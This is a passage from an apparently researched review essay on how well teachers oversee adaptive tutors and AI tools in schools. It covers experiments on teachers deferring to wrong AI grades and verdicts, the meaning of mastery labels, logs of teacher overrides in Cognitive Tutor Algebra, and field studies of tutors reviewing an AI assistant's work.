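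Studies of newer dashboards have mostly asked teachers what they think of them. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) presents a tool that summarises students' conversations with an AI so that the instructor doesn't have to read them. Six instructors rated it 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.67 for saving time. They also said they couldn't see what the student had typed or what the AI had replied, which made it harder to judge how the tool had reached its conclusions. One of them liked the summaries partly because they protected students' privacy, which adding the full transcript would reduce.

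*LearnLens* (2025) reports an even earlier stage of testing, in which two sixth-grade teachers commented on a dashboard while a researcher guided them through it. They never used it on their own. Such interviews are a sensible way to improve a design, but nobody showed the six instructors a false summary, so they could have rated a dashboard that was often wrong just as highly.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

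In *AI Knows Best*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) planted errors. The participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 other adults recruited online, all of whom first completed a short training module on praise. They then read messages in which a tutor praised a pupil after a mathematics problem, and judged whether the praise was effective. The study counted praise as effective if it was specific and mentioned the pupil's effort, so "good job" fails.

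Participants judged 20 messages with no help and 20 with each of four displays. One display gave only the AI's verdict, and the others added written reasons, highlighting in the message, or both. The AI was GPT-4, and the researchers arranged for it to misjudge four messages in each set of 20. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it.

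| What participants saw besides the message | Tutors wrong when AI was wrong | Other adults wrong when AI was wrong | Tutors wrong when AI was right | Other adults wrong when AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| AI's verdict | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Verdict and reasons | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| Verdict, reasons and highlighting | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

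As the top row shows, people got more than half of these messages wrong even without seeing a verdict, so the AI doesn't account for all of the 76%. The bare verdict raised the tutors' error rate by about 14 percentage points and the other adults' by about 22.

Written reasons made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. For the tutors, adding reasons to the verdict cut errors by 5 points when the AI was right and raised them by 9 points when it was wrong. The 9-point increase matters more for someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes. With 16 right verdicts and 4 wrong ones, tutors made about 0.8 fewer errors on the right verdicts and 0.4 more on the wrong ones, a small net gain that wasn't statistically significant. If tutors reacted the same way to a weaker AI, the reasons would cause more errors than they prevented once the AI was right less than about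 64% of the time.

Participants also spent longer on messages with any kind of explanation, between ten and thirteen seconds, compared with six or seven for those with only the verdict. No group reached the 80% that the AI scored alone. The adults who weren't tutors came closest, with 77%.

Chen and colleagues' description of the tutors as experts who relied too little on the AI seems too strong. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and without the AI they got 70% right, compared with 71% for the other adults. They were less willing to defer to the AI, which helped them when it was wrong and hurt them when it was right, but they were no better at telling when it was right. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when the person checking the AI really does know more. Judging the praise also required no knowledge of mathematics.

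### Harsh grades in Greece

An experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece used a task closer to their ordinary work. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos published it in June 2026, and Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* summarises it. Each teacher reviewed a piece of student work with a suggested grade and then gave a final one. The suggestion was always wrong, and PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that it was 5 out of 10 for work that deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the suggested grade came from an AI or from a person.

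The researchers then measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the correct one. When the suggested grade was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if teachers thought the suggestion came from an AI than if they thought it came from a colleague. For example, if teachers correcting a colleague ended up one mark too low, those correcting an AI would end up 1.22 marks too low. When the suggestion was too generous, its supposed source made no detectable difference.

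This asymmetry could matter for adaptive tutors. A learner model that underestimates a pupil resembles a harsh grader and can keep a capable pupil on easy work. It is a reasonable guess that teachers would react to an estimate of mastery as they do to a grade.

EducationHQ, an Australian news site, reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who called themselves confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The researchers couldn't assign confidence at random, so it may not have caused the difference. Being comfortable with software is also different from knowing how it fails, since a teacher may be confident because her tools have always worked.

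It is still unclear whether training in AI would help. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered an experiment that compares grades given by teachers with no AI, with AI but no training, and with AI and training. Megalokonomou complains in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

Short written cases like these have clear limits. The teacher has never met the pupil, and no parent will call about the grade. In her own class she would remember that the pupil did well last week, which should make a harsh grade easier to spot, but she would also have many other things to do. In the experiment she was shown the work and had to enter a grade, whereas she can ignore a real dashboard.

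The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to fix its mistakes when they had a more favourable view of AI and when a correction took extra work. Similarly, a teacher will probably move a pupil back a unit less often if she has to go through four menus than if there is a button next to his name, however good her judgement is.

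### Trainee teachers and the source of advice

*AI, Expert or Peer* (2025) complicates the idea, which the Greek result might suggest, that the word "AI" makes advice more persuasive. In this study, 273 trainee teachers each revised a learning goal for mathematics after receiving a written comment on it from an expert, a fellow trainee or a language model. They weren't told which. When they had to guess, they correctly identified the source of 46% of the comments by peers, 40% of those by experts and 36% of those by the language model. Random guessing would give about 33%. They seem to have based their guesses on the length of the comment.

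Trainees rated the language model's comments more highly when they believed a person had written them. But this belief didn't affect how much of the advice they used, which was associated only with the quality of the comment. They used about 52% of the language model's advice, a larger share than for any other source.

These trainees were mildly prejudiced against AI in their ratings but still followed good advice. This is encouraging, but the study included no planted errors, so it can't show whether they would have rejected a confident but wrong comment. Trainees also have little experience to judge advice by. A teacher who has taught fractions for twenty years might be quicker to see that a suggestion won't work, or quicker to dismiss a good one.

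### Explanations, trust and training

Much of the research on explanations for teachers is about whether the explanations increase trust. *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance* tested several kinds of explanation on 41 chemistry teachers. Teachers who understood the system's recommendations better also trusted them more and accepted them more often. Explanations based on knowledge of the subject were easier to understand than those based on data.

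A chemistry teacher would understandably rather read that a pupil confuses atoms with molecules than see a chart of statistical weights, because she can check that claim against the pupil's answers. But accepting more recommendations is an improvement only if they are good, and Chen and colleagues found that written reasons made bad verdicts more persuasive too.

Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues (2022), in *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology and a professional development program*, address the opposite worry, that teachers will reject useful tools because of misconceptions and fears about AI. They present a training programme meant to increase trust. This is reasonable for a teacher who refuses to open a decent program because she thinks it will take her job, but it could make a teacher who already accepts every dashboard suggestion a worse overseer.

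Nazaretsky and colleagues' practical advice avoids much of this problem. They argue that teachers should be able to review, change or override an AI's recommendations before pupils receive them, and that this control is the key to winning teachers' trust. It also gives teachers a chance to catch errors, though they still have to recognise them.

Holstein and Aleven cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see more of how a model made its predictions were less able to detect and correct its errors, apparently because there was too much to take in. This fits with what teachers valued in Lumilo, since they wanted to see the pupil's mistakes rather than the workings of the learner model. But evidence about the pupil doesn't guarantee that people will catch the AI's errors either. Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment could read every message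 in full and still went along with the AI.

To separate these effects, researchers need to vary the explanation while keeping the advice the same. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, an experiment registered for autumn 2025, teachers grade short pieces of work with no AI, with a suggested grade, or with the same grade plus some context and a one-sentence explanation.

Explanations may help the pupil more than the teacher. In *Examining the Role of Automation Transparency in Learning with Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Pharmer (2023) used a program to teach people to assemble shapes, and it sent them back to study whatever they got wrong. Her findings suggest that this works best when the program tells learners why they are repeating something. The study was a master's thesis on an assembly task, so it is only weak evidence about schools. A pupil who knows why he is repeating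 fractions can also object that he only mistyped an answer.

### What "mastered" is worth

A teacher who reads her dashboard carefully can still be misled if its labels don't mean what she thinks they mean. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested one of the most common labels on more than 6,000 middle school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In March 2026 the pupils spent one mathematics lesson on NUMI, a practice program with videos and exercises. One of the two groups compared also had an AI tutor that avoided giving answers. About a week later the pupils took a short test.

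The program randomly assigned some pupils to a mastery rule, which required them to watch at least a minute of the video and answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The others could move on after attempting one question. On the first exercise, the rule raised the share of pupils who answered three in a row correctly by 28.7 percentage points, but the rule by itself produced no clear gain on the later test.

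Part of the explanation is that the rule changed what pupils had to demonstrate. Without it, a girl who already knew the topic could answer one question and leave before the program could record a run of three. The rule made her stay and complete the run, so her record improved even though she had learned nothing new.

Another possible reason is luck, since pupils who attempt more questions have more chances of a lucky run. The rule led pupils to attempt 4.62 more questions on average but to get only 1.23 more right, so much of the extra practice consisted of wrong answers. A pupil who guesses right 40% of the time has a one in sixteen chance of getting the first three questions right, but almost a one in three chance of getting three in a row somewhere in ten questions. NUMI's questions may be much harder to guess, but any rule that lets pupils try until they succeed has this effect to some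 degree.

Pupils also forget, and three similar questions a minute after a worked solution are easier than one question a week later. The trial shows that a teacher can't compare two classes by counting ticks if only one class had to earn them before moving on. It doesn't prove that mastery rules are useless, because pupils had only one lesson in which to learn and the later test had only one question for each type of exercise.

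The AI tutor had almost the opposite effect on the record. Pupils with the tutor completed about one question fewer on the first exercise and worked more slowly, but they needed fewer attempts to recover from mistakes. Pupils with both the tutor and the mastery rule scored about three points higher on the later question for that exercise than pupils with the rule alone. The difference was only marginally significant, though about as large as the whole benefit of having practised the topic. A dashboard that ranked pupils by questions completed would have placed those with the tutor lower.

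### Stricter thresholds

A school might hope to make the mastery label more accurate by requiring more correct answers. *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, by Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues, tested this in ALEKS, an adaptive program used mainly for mathematics and chemistry, with over seven million users. All four researchers work for the company that makes ALEKS.

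ALEKS gives a pupil one point for a right answer, or two if it directly follows another right answer, and usually takes one away for a wrong answer. It has a low threshold of three points, which a pupil can reach with two right answers in a row, and a high threshold of five points, which takes at least three right answers. The program normally uses the low threshold for topics the pupil may already know. From April 2023 it assigned the high threshold at random to 5% of the topics pupils started and the low threshold to another 5%. It later added some of these topics to a progress test to measure what pupils remembered.

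Pupils were less likely to forget a topic they had learned under the high threshold, but the advantage shrank with time. Requiring an extra right answer therefore helps somewhat, especially if the next unit builds on the topic straight away, though it is a poor substitute for testing pupils on it again a month later.

In the researchers' earlier, non-randomised study, pupils got about 80% of questions on a topic right soon after ALEKS marked it as mastered. Over time, this fell to a little under 70% for topics with the low threshold and about 55% for topics with the high one. The high-threshold topics were harder to begin with, because ALEKS used that threshold only for topics it predicted pupils didn't know. A teacher who saw only the two later figures might wrongly conclude that extra practice harms memory.

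A dashboard could help here without explaining any statistics, by showing when the pupil last got the skill right. The label "Adding fractions: mastered" encourages the teacher to move on. If the dashboard showed "three right answers in October" instead, she might put 1/3 + 1/4 on the board to see whether the pupil can still do it.

### Tutors built for inspection

Some researchers would rather change the tutor than add explanations to it afterwards. Kadir's design uses readable rules, in a fixed order of priority, to choose each teaching move, and a language model only to word it. If one rule calls for a full hint because a pupil seems stuck, but the pupil hasn't attempted the question, a higher-priority rule blocks the hint and the log records this.

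When a teacher reads in the log that the tutor refused a hint because the pupil had made no attempt, that is the actual reason. A language model that writes its own justification may give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The log doesn't cover the wording of hints, though. If the rules select a minimal hint but the language model's phrasing gives the answer away, the log will still record a minimal hint.

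Kadir had six educators and education researchers compare 24 pairs of dialogues without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred the rule-based tutor in about 92% of comparisons, most clearly for how it supported a struggling pupil. This is good evidence that specialists like how the tutor teaches, although they were judging finished dialogues with invented pupils. Kadir didn't ask teachers to use the log to find a bad decision, so the claim that it makes oversight easier is still untested.

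*An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (Happe, Fuchß and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor whose teaching material can be inspected. The tutor, built for a programming course for 14- to 16-year-olds, answers from text files in which every passage has a label such as "hint", "misconception" or "solution (do not show)". Its instructions tell the language model to use only these files, start with hints and never reveal the solutions. Unlike Kadir's rules, these are instructions that the model may fail to follow.

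The trial of this tutor involved 13 students and teachers, who mainly said how useful and easy to use they found it. Teachers thought it could complement their lessons. Nobody measured whether teachers found or corrected errors in the files, but the design would give them an unusually powerful override. If a hint about even numbers is misleading, a teacher can rewrite it once and the tutor will draw on the new version for every pupil, so a bad correction would reach them all too. She needs to know enough programming to see what is wrong with the hint, but she doesn't need to know how a language model works.

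## What software logs show about teachers who override the tutor

The power to override a tutor helps pupils only if teachers use it. Software logs are good evidence of how often they do, because the program records everything a teacher does in it, including actions she may not remember. In *Mastery Learning in Practice*, Israni, Pane and Sales (2018) examined two years of these logs from Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a high school course that combined a textbook with an adaptive tutor.

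The records come from a trial that RAND, an American research organisation, ran between 2007 and 2010. Software tutors then gave hints that their developers had prepared in advance, so these logs can't show whether teachers would catch a bad explanation from an LLM tutor. But teachers today still have to decide whether to leave a pupil where the software has put him.

### Four ways to leave a section

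RAND randomly assigned schools to use the course or keep their usual algebra teaching. The high school part of the trial covered 73 schools and nearly 18,700 pupils, with a new group of pupils in the second year. Each week, the course had two lessons on the software and three with the teacher, according to What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), a review by a US government service that grades education research. Teachers had four days of training, including how to use the software's data. They taught algebra for a living, so most were probably specialists in algebra teaching but not in AI.

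Israni and colleagues used the 18 high schools with the most complete logs, which had 4,460 pupils over the two years. The software divided algebra into units and each unit into sections. A pupil could leave a section in four ways:

- He mastered it. The learner model judged that he had learned every skill in the section, and the software moved him on.
- The software promoted him. He had used up the section's problems without mastering its skills, and the software moved him on anyway.
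- His teacher reassigned him to another section, earlier or later in the course.
- He left it unfinished, for instance because the school year ended.

| How the section ended | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 113,374 (84.7%) | 79,874 (80.8%) |
| Promoted by the software | 17,561 (13.1%) | 14,477 (14.7%) |
| Reassigned by the teacher | 1,082 (0.8%) | 2,042 (2.1%) |
| Unfinished | 1,796 (1.3%) | 2,412 (2.4%) |

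The course was based on mastery learning, in which pupils move on only when they have learned the material. The software moved pupils on without mastery far more often than the teachers did. In an average class of thirty, it did so about 215 times each year. The teacher reassigned pupils about 13 times in the first year and 31 times in the second.

A teacher who checks a pupil's work and rightly leaves him where he is produces the same log as one who never looks, so the 1% isn't evidence of neglect. The 215 promotions are more troubling, because in each case the software had classified a pupil as not having learned something. That comes to about six a week in each class. Many teachers may have gone over to help, but the logs wouldn't show it.

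### Why teachers moved pupils

The logs don't record teachers' reasons, so Israni and colleagues inferred them from what the rest of the class was doing in the three states with the most reassignments. They found three patterns.

Some teachers reassigned pupils to help them catch up with the class. In about 40% of reassignments, at least three-quarters of the class had already mastered the section or been promoted from it. Other teachers moved many pupils out of the same section on the same day, possibly so that the class would reach a topic before a state exam. This became much more common in Texas in the second year. Some teachers seem to have disliked particular sections. In Michigan in the second year, teachers moved almost every pupil who started certain sections out of them.

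In another kind of override, a teacher tests a pupil on paper and sends him back to a skill that the software counts as learned. Teachers sent pupils back to an earlier unit in only 2% of reassignments in the first year and 8% in the second, or roughly 20 and 160 cases out of more than 230,000 sections. Some of these don't look like individual corrections, because 44 of the second-year cases went from the unit on Pythagoras' theorem to the same earlier unit on exponents. Teachers may also have sent pupils back a section within a unit, which these figures leave out. The most common move was forward to the next unit (52% of reassignments in the first year and 24% in the second).

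Teachers mostly used the override to manage the pace of the course. This is a legitimate use, and a teacher with an exam in May may have no better option. But it involves little checking of the learner model, because a teacher can see that a student is four sections behind without judging whether the software's estimate of the student's knowledge is correct.

The decision may not even have been hers. Israni and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in reassignment went with each level of the school system:

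| Level | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| State | 20% | 21% |
| School | 30% | 43% |
| Classroom | 7% | 6% |
| Pupil | 3% | 1% |
| Unit of the course | 16% | 14% |

A pupil's school therefore predicted his chance of reassignment much better than his classroom did. The exception was Kentucky in the second year, where half the variation was between classrooms. The researchers conclude that school or state policies largely determined what teachers did. Teachers might also have copied their colleagues without any policy. Either way, a course on AI for individual teachers might change little in a school where nobody uses the override.

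The tiny share for pupils measures only whether teachers reassigned some pupils repeatedly. A teacher who moved twenty different pupils once each, for good individual reasons, would barely raise it.

The exact percentages may also be wrong. The paper uses π/3 for the leftover variation in its model, where the usual value is π²/3. If this is more than a misprint, the school's share would be nearer 20% in the first year and 33% in the second. It would still be the largest of the five.

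### Reassigned pupils and their test scores

Pupils whom a teacher had reassigned at least once scored 0.15 SD lower on the final algebra test than classmates with similar earlier scores and backgrounds (margin of error 0.06). A loss of that size would move a median pupil to about the 44th percentile, and is nearly three-quarters as large as the benefit RAND found from the whole course in the second year.

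The result may be confounded, meaning that something else both led to the reassignment and lowered the score. Suppose a boy misses three weeks in February and falls behind, so his teacher moves him forward to join the others. He will probably do worse on the final test whether or not she moves him. The researchers adjusted for a test at the start of the year, but that test couldn't reflect what happened in February.

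Israni and colleagues calculated how much an unmeasured factor could distort the result. If the factor predicted both reassignment and final scores as strongly as the first test did, the plausible range would be –0.29 to –0.01 SD, which barely excludes zero. A weaker factor, comparable to the next-best predictors in their data, would give a range of –0.22 to –0.08 SD. They think confounding may matter a good deal but probably doesn't explain the whole result.

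That seems slightly too confident. In the catching-up pattern, falling behind is the reason for the reassignment, so it could predict reassignment much better than a test from the start of the year. The calculation doesn't cover a factor that strong.

The number of reassignments gives another reason to doubt that reassignment harmed pupils' algebra. Pupils with one reassignment scored 0.15 SD lower than classmates with none, and pupils with two scored 0.16 SD lower. If each reassignment set a pupil back, two should set them back more than one. The similar scores fit better with the idea that these pupils were already struggling. This evidence isn't decisive, because the margins of error are wide and few pupils had more than two reassignments.

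The comparison also provides almost no evidence about moving a whole class, because it compares reassigned pupils with classmates who were not reassigned, and a whole-class move leaves no such classmates. The 0.15 figure therefore applies mostly to pupils whom a teacher singled out.

The estimated effect varied widely between classrooms, with a standard deviation of 0.18. It was negative in most but positive in some. If the effects followed a bell curve around –0.15, reassignment would have helped in about one classroom in five. The analysis doesn't relate these differences to anything about the teachers. It would be useful to know what teachers in the classrooms where reassignment helped did differently, and whether they knew more about algebra, their pupils or the software. Software makers could help by adding one click whenever a teacher moves a pupil, to choose a reason such as "already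 knows this", "stuck" or "class is moving on".

Another study of the same trial shows how much such results depend on the method. In *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology*, Sales and Pane (2018) asked whether pupils benefited from requesting hints. They estimated a negative effect when they compared frequent hint users with similar pupils who seldom asked, and again when they estimated how much of the course's benefit came through hints. But a third method suggested that pupils who asked for more hints may have gained more from the course as a whole.

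These answers can all be true. Struggling pupils may ask for the most hints and have the most to gain from a tutor, even if the hints don't help them much. The estimate for reassignment, like the first comparison for hints, compares pupils only within the group that used the software, so it can't show whether reassigned pupils were better or worse off than they would have been in a school without the tutor.

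### The benefit that came in the second year

In the first year, high school pupils who took the course scored 0.10 SD lower than pupils in the comparison schools, with a margin of error of 0.2. In the second year they scored 0.22 SD higher, with the same margin.

Yet schools followed the software's design less closely in the second year. The median pupil spent 24 hours using the software, down from 33. Some schools in Texas, Kentucky and Michigan asked Carnegie Learning, which makes the tutor, for customised versions that omitted or reordered units. Teachers also reassigned pupils at more than twice the earlier rate.

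Teachers reassigned pupils 91 times between August and December of the first year and 688 times in the same months of the second, so they were certainly readier to use the override. Perhaps they had also learned when to depart from the software, but the rise in reassignment affected only about one extra section in eighty, far too few to explain such a large change in scores. And if teachers had become good at choosing whom to move, one would hope to see reassigned pupils doing at least as well as their classmates. Israni and colleagues suggest that teachers may also have directed time on the software towards the pupils who gained most from it.

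Most of the reordering came from the customised versions, which schools requested to match state standards, exam dates or local teaching plans. If departing from the standard course did help, the people who planned the year in advance probably deserve the credit. A pupil may learn more when the software covers linear equations in the same week as his teacher. The lab-in-charges in Uttar Pradesh similarly assigned units that the mathematics teachers had just finished.

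Alternatively, the software's sequence and mastery requirement may matter less than its designers believed. Sales and Pane (2017), in *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested whether mastery drives the benefit. If it does, pupils whom the software often promotes without mastery should gain less from the course.

The difficulty is that pupils in the comparison schools never used the tutor, so nobody knows how many sections they would have mastered. Sales and Pane dealt with this through a method called principal stratification. They began by estimating how readily each pupil who used the tutor mastered sections, allowing for the fact that some sections are harder than others:

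Chance of mastering a section = 1 / (1 + e^–(η – δ))

Here η is the pupil's tendency to master sections and δ is the section's difficulty. A pupil whose η equals δ has a 50% chance of mastering the section, and a pupil whose η is 1 higher than δ has a 73% chance. The researchers then worked out how η related to pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds, and used that relationship to predict η for pupils in the comparison schools. Finally, they compared the test scores of pupils who had used the tutor with those of pupils who hadn't but had similar values of η.

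Among the 5,308 pupils analysed in the second year, those with a greater tendency to master sections (η) seemed to gain less from the course. The estimated benefit was 0.083 SD smaller for a pupil at the 75th percentile of η than for one at the 25th. The 95% interval runs from 0.212 SD smaller to 0.045 SD larger, so there may be no difference. Pupils' characteristics explained only about 39% of the variation in η, so the predictions for the comparison schools are rough.

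This is mildly reassuring about the 215 promotions a year in each class, since the pupils who had most of them still seem to have benefited from the course. But it doesn't show that promotion without mastery is good for anyone. Pupils who master fewer sections are mostly weaker at algebra to begin with, and the tutor may help weaker pupils more. They might have gained even more if a teacher had stepped in each time. Sales and Pane also left out sections that ended in reassignment, so their result is about the software's decisions, not the teachers' overrides.

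The benefit may also have risen for reasons unrelated to how closely schools followed the software. Teachers were in their second year with a new textbook and routine, and courses often go badly the first time. RAND had assigned schools to the whole course, including the three lessons a week away from the computer, so improvements in those lessons would also have raised the measured benefit. Chance may have contributed too, since the two years' margins of error overlap and What Works Clearinghouse marks neither high school result as statistically significant.

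Growing familiarity with the course is the most likely main explanation because it requires the fewest assumptions. The customised versions may also have contributed. The trial provides very little evidence that the course began to work because teachers had learned to correct the tutor.

### Teachers' decisions in current software

*Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (Jin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) combined logs from MATHia, Carnegie Learning's current tutor, for 339 pupils in 14 classes with teachers' own records of which pupils they had visited during lessons. A visit is not an override, but a teacher would often learn from a visit that she needs to override the tutor.

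Pupils who had received help earlier were more likely to receive it again, even after the researchers accounted for whether those pupils were currently idle or struggling. Help was associated with better learning in the same lesson but didn't predict faster learning in later ones. Returning to the same pupils may be sensible, since a teacher knows who usually needs her, but it means that a pupil who hasn't had a visit tends not to get one.

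Jin and colleagues also interviewed nine mathematics teachers, who said they tried to share their attention fairly. When a signal showed that a pupil was doing well, they seldom did more than offer praise. This is reasonable in a busy lesson, but it means they would rarely check a pupil whom the software overrated.

Reports that teachers can read after the lesson might fill some of that gap. Lim, Heffernan and Sales, in *Evaluating the Effects of Assignment Report Usage on Student Outcomes*, studied 330 teachers who were new to ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform where teachers choose the assignments. Some of the teachers, chosen at random, saw a pop-up message urging them to open the report on their pupils' work. The researchers used the difference between the groups to estimate the effect of reading the report.

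When teachers read the report, more of their pupils completed the next assignment, much as the weekly emails to Zearn teachers raised completion. Reading it had no significant effect on how well pupils did on that assignment, compared with what would be predicted from their earlier work. The estimate applies only to teachers who would read a report if a pop-up prompted them, but not otherwise.

ASSISTments also has a setting that teachers can switch on to give a pupil a similar problem as soon as he gets one wrong. This is anticipatory oversight in Baum and Laux's terms. *When the Finish Line Moves*, by Lim, Pei and colleagues, uses logs from 2023 to 2025 to compare pupils who got the extra problem with pupils who made a mistake on the same work but whose teachers had left the setting off.

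In the analysis of almost 40,000 pupils' first encounters with the setting, those who got the extra problem scored 3.6 percentage points higher on the next one. However, a typical pupil's chance of finishing the assignment fell from about 87% to 85%. Weaker pupils had both a larger gain on the next problem and a larger fall in completion.

The extra work doesn't seem to fully explain the lower completion. In a larger analysis of more than four million assignment attempts, completion was still lower after the researchers accounted for assignment length. They suspect pupils get discouraged when an assignment gets longer just as they make a mistake.

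Teachers chose whether to use the setting, so those who switched it on may have differed in other ways. The study also didn't measure learning over a longer period. If the pattern is real, a teacher could easily miss it, because in a class of thirty, a fall from 87% to 85% is less than one pupil per assignment.

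## Field studies of teachers working with adaptive tutors

Software logs record what a teacher clicked, but not what she noticed or why she stopped looking. To learn that, researchers have to follow teachers at work. Faas and colleagues did this at Saarland University in Germany, where eight tutors on a statistics course oversaw an AI assistant for three months alongside their normal teaching.

### Eight statistics tutors at Saarland

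The assistant discussed weekly exercises with 159 students in a chat window. Each tutor had to read at least five of these conversations a week, with the students' names removed, and write comments on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors skipped most of the 2,493 interactions.

Every tutor knew enough statistics to teach the course. They still found the reviewing repetitive, and several called it boring or tiring. They also couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference.

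For the first eight weeks, the tutors' comments did not change the assistant. The lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality before letting them affect students, so the researchers used them only once, in week nine, to rewrite the assistant's instructions. The tutors therefore knew enough to oversee the assistant but had almost no power to change the outcome, and they also seem to have become less willing to do the job. They mentioned it less and less in their weekly meetings. One said it was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

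The new instructions were mainly to keep explanations of context short and to give less away in hints. The tutors had apparently objected more to how the assistant taught than to its statistics, much as the expert tutors in the LearnLM trial mostly changed the pacing and tone of drafts. Judging the hints still required some knowledge of statistics, because only someone who can solve the exercise can tell how much of the solution a hint reveals.

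But the tutors had no agreed standard for a good hint. One tutor realised they had seen a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another. If a student asks why a smaller sample gives a wider confidence interval, one tutor might want the assistant to explain, while another might want it to ask what the student thinks. Both tutors know the answer, so knowing more statistics wouldn't settle their disagreement. Faas and colleagues conclude that the people responsible for the course or the software have to decide what the assistant should do. Otherwise, the decision is left to whichever tutor opens the conversation.

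### What a better interface could and couldn't fix

In week nine the researchers also gave the tutors new tools. The most popular was a filter for choosing conversations, for instance by length, which made the work less monotonous. The tutors also liked a page for sharing interesting conversations, which they had already been doing through private channels. They valued comments on their reviews but wanted them more often.

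The tutors could now also message students directly, and some did so to address a specific problem instead of hoping a general comment would reach the assistant. But the students couldn't reply, so the messages did little to make the tutors feel connected to them.

Seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher after the changes, and the eighth gave the same rating as before. But at the final workshop, all eight were still unsure what effect their comments had. An interface can show tutors the effect of their corrections only if those corrections change the assistant's behaviour.

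With this filter, tutors who choose the most interesting conversations may never open the short, dull ones in which the assistant just gives the answer. A course could let tutors choose three of their five conversations and assign the other two at random.

Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant, for example about how language models work. Faas and colleagues see a risk in making such learning a bigger part of the job, because a tutor whose ideas come partly from the assistant is less able to judge it independently.

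The tutors had only about three weeks with the new tools, and the researchers studied how the work felt, not how many bad answers the tutors missed. Eight people are enough to show how oversight can fail, because one clear case proves that a competent tutor can contradict herself, but far too few to show how often it fails. If 30% of all tutors shared a habit, there would still be about a 6% chance that nobody in a random group of eight had it.

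### Teachers who did more than the design allowed for

Kessler's *In Computer-Directed Learning Environments, teachers remain an important part of the equation* describes a study he conducted with Melissa Boston and Mary Kay Stein of 10 educators and 134 students using a cognitive tutor, a type of adaptive tutor, to learn proportional reasoning. The designers had left the teacher little to do, and the researchers had planned to train teachers to run the software as designed. But their first observations showed that teachers were already doing more than planned, changing how students dealt with both the software and the mathematics.

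They identified four patterns. Imagine a pupil stuck on a recipe that uses two cups of flour for every three eggs, who has to work out how many eggs go with six cups:

- The teacher leaves him to the software's hints, as the designers intended.
- She takes over and works through the problem on his screen.
- She helps him use the software, perhaps by showing him where to enter the ratio.
- She helps him with the mathematics, perhaps by asking what happens to the eggs if he doubles the flour.

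A supervisor who knows the software but not the mathematics can show the pupil where to enter the ratio, but she will find it much harder to ask him a good question about the eggs. If she takes over, the learner model may record her answers as his.

Kessler reports clear connections between these patterns and the kinds of thinking students did. The teachers weren't assigned to patterns at random, so the students' thinking may have partly influenced the patterns, since it is easier to have a mathematical conversation with a student who is already thinking about the mathematics.

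### Teachers who checked an AI's feedback

LLM tutors give teachers much more to read. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), 21 secondary teachers in Washington State tried a platform called Colleague AI with more than 600 students for seven weeks. The teachers set up conversations between students and the AI, and could watch them live or read the transcripts or the AI's summaries.

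The teachers rated over 140 summaries. They judged about two-thirds fully accurate and found at least minor problems in the rest. If that held for a class of thirty, about ten summaries would need some correction, and the teacher wouldn't know which ten without reading the transcripts.

Some of the errors were about the students. A few curious students used their conversations mainly to test what the AI could do, and the platform tended to report them as less engaged and in need of extra academic support. Their teachers recognised the mistake because they knew the students. A substitute who didn't know them, even one with a mathematics degree, might have believed the report and given remedial work to a student who was able but bored.

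Teachers who had already used AI in their teaching gave students clearer instructions and tended to run more activities, while those who hadn't often tried only once. This suggests that familiarity with AI helps teachers use such a tool, but it is weaker evidence that familiarity helps them catch the tool's mistakes.

The same pilot included AI grading, which Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, describe in more detail. Nineteen teachers used it, and their students submitted 936 pieces of work. Teachers liked the written comments more than the scores, and some of the faults they reported were fairly easy to see:

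- The AI marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10, although a marine biology teacher had set the assignment out of 10. She or he needed to know the assignment to catch this, but no marine biology.
- It took off marks for things that weren't in the marking scheme. Anyone who compared the two carefully could have found this.
- It applied standards beyond the students' current level. To see this, an engineering teacher had to know what the class could reasonably do.

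Students caught some problems too. In an eleventh-grade English class, they asked their teacher why the AI had praised their work and then given it a low score.

Faults in the comments themselves probably took more subject knowledge to find. Of the 13 teachers who returned a survey, about 18% called the comments incorrect or misleading, and another 24% called them vague or unhelpful. The researchers relied on surveys, interviews and platform records, and didn't have independent markers check all 936 pieces of work, so the pilot shows which errors teachers noticed but not how many they missed.

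Most of the teachers made small changes to the AI-written marking schemes, and none made major ones. The schemes may have been good, or the teachers may have checked them lightly.

The pilot also differed somewhat from ordinary work. The teachers were paid volunteers who spent roughly five to ten hours a week on it, and four others dropped out at the start because they lacked time. Teachers with less time and less interest would probably catch fewer faults. Some of the researchers worked for the platform's developer.

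### Seven mathematics teachers and ChatGPT

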